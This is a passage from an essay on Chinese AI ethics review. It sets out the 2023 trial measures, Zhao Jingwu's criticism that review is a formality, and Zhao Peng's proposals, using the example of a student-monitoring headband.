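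There is also no record of him advising on an official AI law, and his documented advice on technology is limited to his work on the laboratory animal rules. The NPC put AI legislation in its work plans for 2025 and 2026 but has published no official draft, according to Legal 500's *Topics and Regulatory Trends in China’s AI Governance*.

### Can review be more than a formality?

In September 2023, a year after Zhao's articles, ten government departments issued trial measures on ethics review for science and technology. Zhou Weijia (周维佳), Sun Yue (孙悦) and Zhou Jiyin (周吉银) explain in *《科技伦理审查办法(试行)》的解读与实施思考* (2024) that the measures require review in many fields and make institutions responsible for it. The government keeps a list of activities with larger ethical risks that need a second review by outside experts. The list extends well beyond medicine to include some algorithms that can sway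 public opinion and some highly autonomous decision systems. The measures also provide for certifying ethics committees and let researchers without an employer ask an outside committee to review their work.

Zhao Jingwu doubts that such a system works in practice. In *人工智能科技伦理审查制度的体系化建构* (2025), he writes that ethics review in China is often a formality or exists only on paper, and that it has failed to control the ethical risks of AI. He blames confusion about what the review is for, which leaves its scope, standards and procedure vague. He also criticises the review for relying on social norms that nobody has to obey, which makes the committees' conclusions moral judgements about whether a project is reasonable.

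Zhao Peng's proposals would partly fix this softness. Guidance with some binding force is stronger than a moral opinion, and state supervision would give a committee's employer a reason to take the committee seriously. Regulating use would also give officials a second chance to act. If a committee approved the headband, they could still stop schools from grading children on their headband scores.

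They do less about formality and may make it worse. A company can hold the required meeting, invite a philosopher and write the minutes without changing anything. Companies are more likely to produce standard documents for such a procedure as more projects have to go through it. Someone outside the company would have to check whether the discussion altered a design, and neither of the 2022 abstracts identifies who would do this or what penalty would follow. The second review in the 2023 measures is one such outside check, but it covers only activities on the list.

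Zhao Jingwu would instead require a review committee only at institutions that work in sensitive fields, and he distinguishes that committee from a general ethics committee. For AI, he would apply review to new applications, unusually serious ethical risks, and large technology companies that act as gatekeepers. Officials would then consider the results alongside safety assessments when deciding how to act. A committee with fewer cases could examine each one properly, and its findings are harder to ignore when they affect what officials do.

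The narrower system would be more likely to miss products that look ordinary at the design stage. If a small company sold the headband as a study aid for home use, a committee might never review it, and problems would begin only when schools started buying it. Zhao Peng's regulation of use could still address them then, if a regulator was monitoring the schools.
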